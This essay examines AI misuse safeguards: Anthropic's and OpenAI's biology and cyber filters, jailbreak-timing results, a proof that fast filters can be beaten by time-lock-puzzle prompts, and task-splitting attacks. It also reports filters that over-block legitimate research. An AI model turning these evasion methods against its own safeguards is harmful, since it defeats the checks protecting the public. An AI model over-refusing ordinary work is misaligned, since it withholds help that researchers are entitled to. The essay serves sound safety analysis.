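Anthropic's filters became much broader when its models became more capable. In June 2026 it offered Mythos 5 to a few approved partners and released Fable 5, the same model with extra filters, to everyone. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Useful and dangerous research can look alike. Makers of live vaccines grow the germ they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom.

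When a filter blocks a request, a less capable model usually answers it instead. This is a safe default of the kind described earlier, and milder than a refusal. According to company data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. But that figure covers all users, and a biologist would have run into the filter constantly.

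In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution to spell out more harmless uses, retrained the filter and cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about health and school biology now get through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic wants to serve professional researchers through a programme for approved users.

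Its cybersecurity filters have the same problem. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing known bugs. The middle two groups are penetration testing, which Fable 5's filters block because they cannot verify that the user has permission, and lower-risk work such as scanning public systems. The filters also block a large share of that lower-risk work as a *safety margin*. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model was better at hacking, but improved filters produced fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

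How much a targeted guarantee can leave out depends on how capable the model is. A weak model can help cause harm in only a small part of biology, so a filter doesn't need to cover the rest. As the model becomes able to help with more difficult research, more of the field becomes dangerous and the filter has to cover it.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI also concentrates on biology and hacking. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first stage of OpenAI's biology safeguard as a fast filter that checks only whether a conversation concerns biology. A second filter, which uses more computation, then examines the conversations that do. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising an attack, so the first stage may miss less, but it also has to send harmless biology conversations, such as students' homework questions, to the second filter.

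For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI combined filters with stronger training of the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI reports that Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests. Refusals at this rate would not stop a persistent attacker on their own, because if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time.

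OpenAI therefore also trained the model to be more cautious with users whom the company has flagged as possibly high-risk. This limits the strictest rules to a few people as well as to certain subjects, but it has no effect on a user until the company flags them.

### How many hours does it take to defeat a safeguard?

Testers have still got past such systems, including Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage filter and every system that the UK AI Security Institute had examined by late 2025. The institute measures progress by the time its experts need. In Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of its attack team, the differences are large:

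| Comparison | Easier to defeat | Harder to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harms compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The middle row is the best evidence in favour of narrow safeguards. The same model was about 30 times as hard to misuse for biology as for other harms, and Davies attributes this to the developer's deliberate investment. General intelligence contributed little to resistance. In a public competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

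The comparison doesn't rule out that developers could protect against all harms equally well. Twenty filters that each refused 0.05% of ordinary requests would together refuse at most 1%. But many other harms are closer to ordinary use, as Fable 5's cybersecurity filters show, so filters for them would probably refuse more ordinary requests.

Safeguards against hacking have since improved. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute also tested Fable 5's cybersecurity filters but warned that the hours this took can't be compared with those for other systems, because the tasks were longer and the methods were new.

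Davies calls time a rough measure. The first row compares the 10 minutes needed to find an attack that was already public with the 7 hours needed to develop a new one. Specialists achieved these times, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Better filters might increase these times indefinitely, but there is a theoretical reason to expect gaps. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no prompt filter can work if it is faster than the model and cannot see inside it.

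The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a fixed amount of computation to open. The solution to one kind is the result of squaring a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N each time. The person who made the puzzle knows the prime factors of N and can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

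A harmful request can be locked in a puzzle that takes longer to solve than the filter is allowed to run, while the model has enough time to solve it and follow the request. The researchers show how to hide such puzzles in prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones, as long as the innocent prompts come from a sufficiently varied source. A filter that blocked the dangerous prompts would block the innocent ones equally often.

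The paper also shows that even a filter with much more computing time fails if the model and the attacker share a secret key. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them also fail for some models. Some harmful outputs are indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter more powerful than the model that produced them.

These results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, and there are good replies to them as an argument against today's safeguards:

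- The theorem says that such a model exists, not that ordinary models behave this way. Ball and colleagues concede that theirs is contrived. They answer that attacks on cryptographic systems have often looked artificial until someone used one, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network.
- Anthropic's probe does see inside the model. If the model opened the puzzle, traces of the request might appear in the activations that the probe reads. The theorem does not cover this case, though nothing proves that a probe would succeed either.
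- The result about outputs needs a kind of harm that is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. A recipe for a known poison is much easier to recognise than a business plan that quietly discriminates against some customers.

The last reply supports targeted guarantees, because designers can limit them to harms that a filter can recognise. This argument becomes weaker as models become capable of original research, since a filter may not identify a new compound as dangerous.

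A developer could also use a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that one would then have to ask why the filter is trustworthy, and why anyone should use the untrusted model at all. A two-stage design can reduce the compute that such a filter requires. Anthropic's probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, so that filter could use many times more compute per query without adding much to the total. But any misuse the probe misses never reaches the second filter.

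### Splitting a harmful task into harmless parts

A filter that judges each request separately can miss a dangerous project if every step is innocent in itself. No single request breaks the rules, so even a perfect filter of this kind would pass them all. Proofs such as the one for erase-and-check don't apply, because they start from a prompt that the filter recognises as harmful.

Blocking each question that could help someone build a weapon would also block everyone who has an honest reason to ask it. Suppose that one in a million people who use a chatbot for laboratory work is planning a weapon, and that a certain question is ten times as common among such people as among the others. After one such question, the odds that the person asking is planning a weapon are still only about one in 100,000. After six different questions like this, the odds would be even if the questions were independent.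 A filter therefore has to assess the questions together.

Developers have started to build safeguards that consider related requests together. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 declined later requests in a conversation because of what its earlier answers already added up to. OpenAI has worked on recognising patterns across several conversations. Both approaches work only if the developer can tell that the requests belong together.

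Anthropic tested its cybersecurity filters with an automatic attacker built from an older Claude model. The attacker could split a task into smaller pieces, use up to 400 turns on it, and go back whenever a filter blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both under their ordinary safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5.

This large improvement shows that splitting a task does not always work. However, the tasks were short hacking exercises. A biological project could take months, and its parts would look more like ordinary research. Fable 5's filters also achieved this result with a wide safety margin, which blocks many harmless parts along with the harmful ones.

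Someone who splits a project must also know which parts it needs and how to combine the answers. The non-experts whom Sharma and colleagues worry about mostly lack this knowledge, and experts, who have it, need less help.

### Layers and fast repairs

Because any single filter has gaps, companies use several defences at once. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% would get through all three, but if they all missed the same attacks, 10% would. Attackers look for these shared gaps, so adding a layer helps most when its mistakes differ from the others'. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters, and used less computation.

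Other layers work after the fact. Companies search past conversations for misuse, ban accounts and pay people who report jailbreaks. When they learn of a jailbreak, they can add it to the training data and update the filter. OpenAI retests each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old gaps have not reopened.

Repair speed matters because a jailbreak only has to be found once. An attack that took seven hours to develop takes minutes to repeat, and anyone who learns of it can use it. If a determined team needs three days to find a new jailbreak and the developer needs one day to notice and repair it, the team has a working attack a quarter of the time. If the repair takes nine days, that rises to three quarters. Anthropic expected Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts and promised quick repairs if a universal jailbreak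 became public. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may be able to use it for much longer.

Jailbreaks differ in how urgently they need repair. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 that scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily others could find the method. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, however easily it works. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in 2021, when nobody knew of the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

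### What a higher cost of attack buys

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing only limits how easy one could be to find. If every hour offered the same chance of success, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be about one success per 580 hours. Fifteen people working full time would put in that many hours in a week. Better attackers could be faster, and the estimate doesn't account for methods that no tester thought of.

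Later tests also gave participants fewer options than a real attacker would have. By June 2026, participants in a public competition had made about 100,000 attempts to get past filters very similar to Fable 5's, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and completed two individual tasks, both among the simpler ones. Anthropic acknowledges that they could not use highly automated attacks or go back in a conversation after a block.

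The number of hours it takes to break a safeguard indicates who can still succeed. A safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours to break will stop most people who have a harmful idea but no special skill, who are the largest group. It will do less against an organised group with money. It may be irrelevant against the most capable attackers, since Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the model's weights.

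Safeguards on one company's model also do not restrict other models. Anyone can switch off the filters on a model whose weights are public, and the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute therefore describes the benefit of strong safeguards as a delay, an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and laboratories can use that time, for example, to improve their defences against disease outbreaks or repair vulnerable software.
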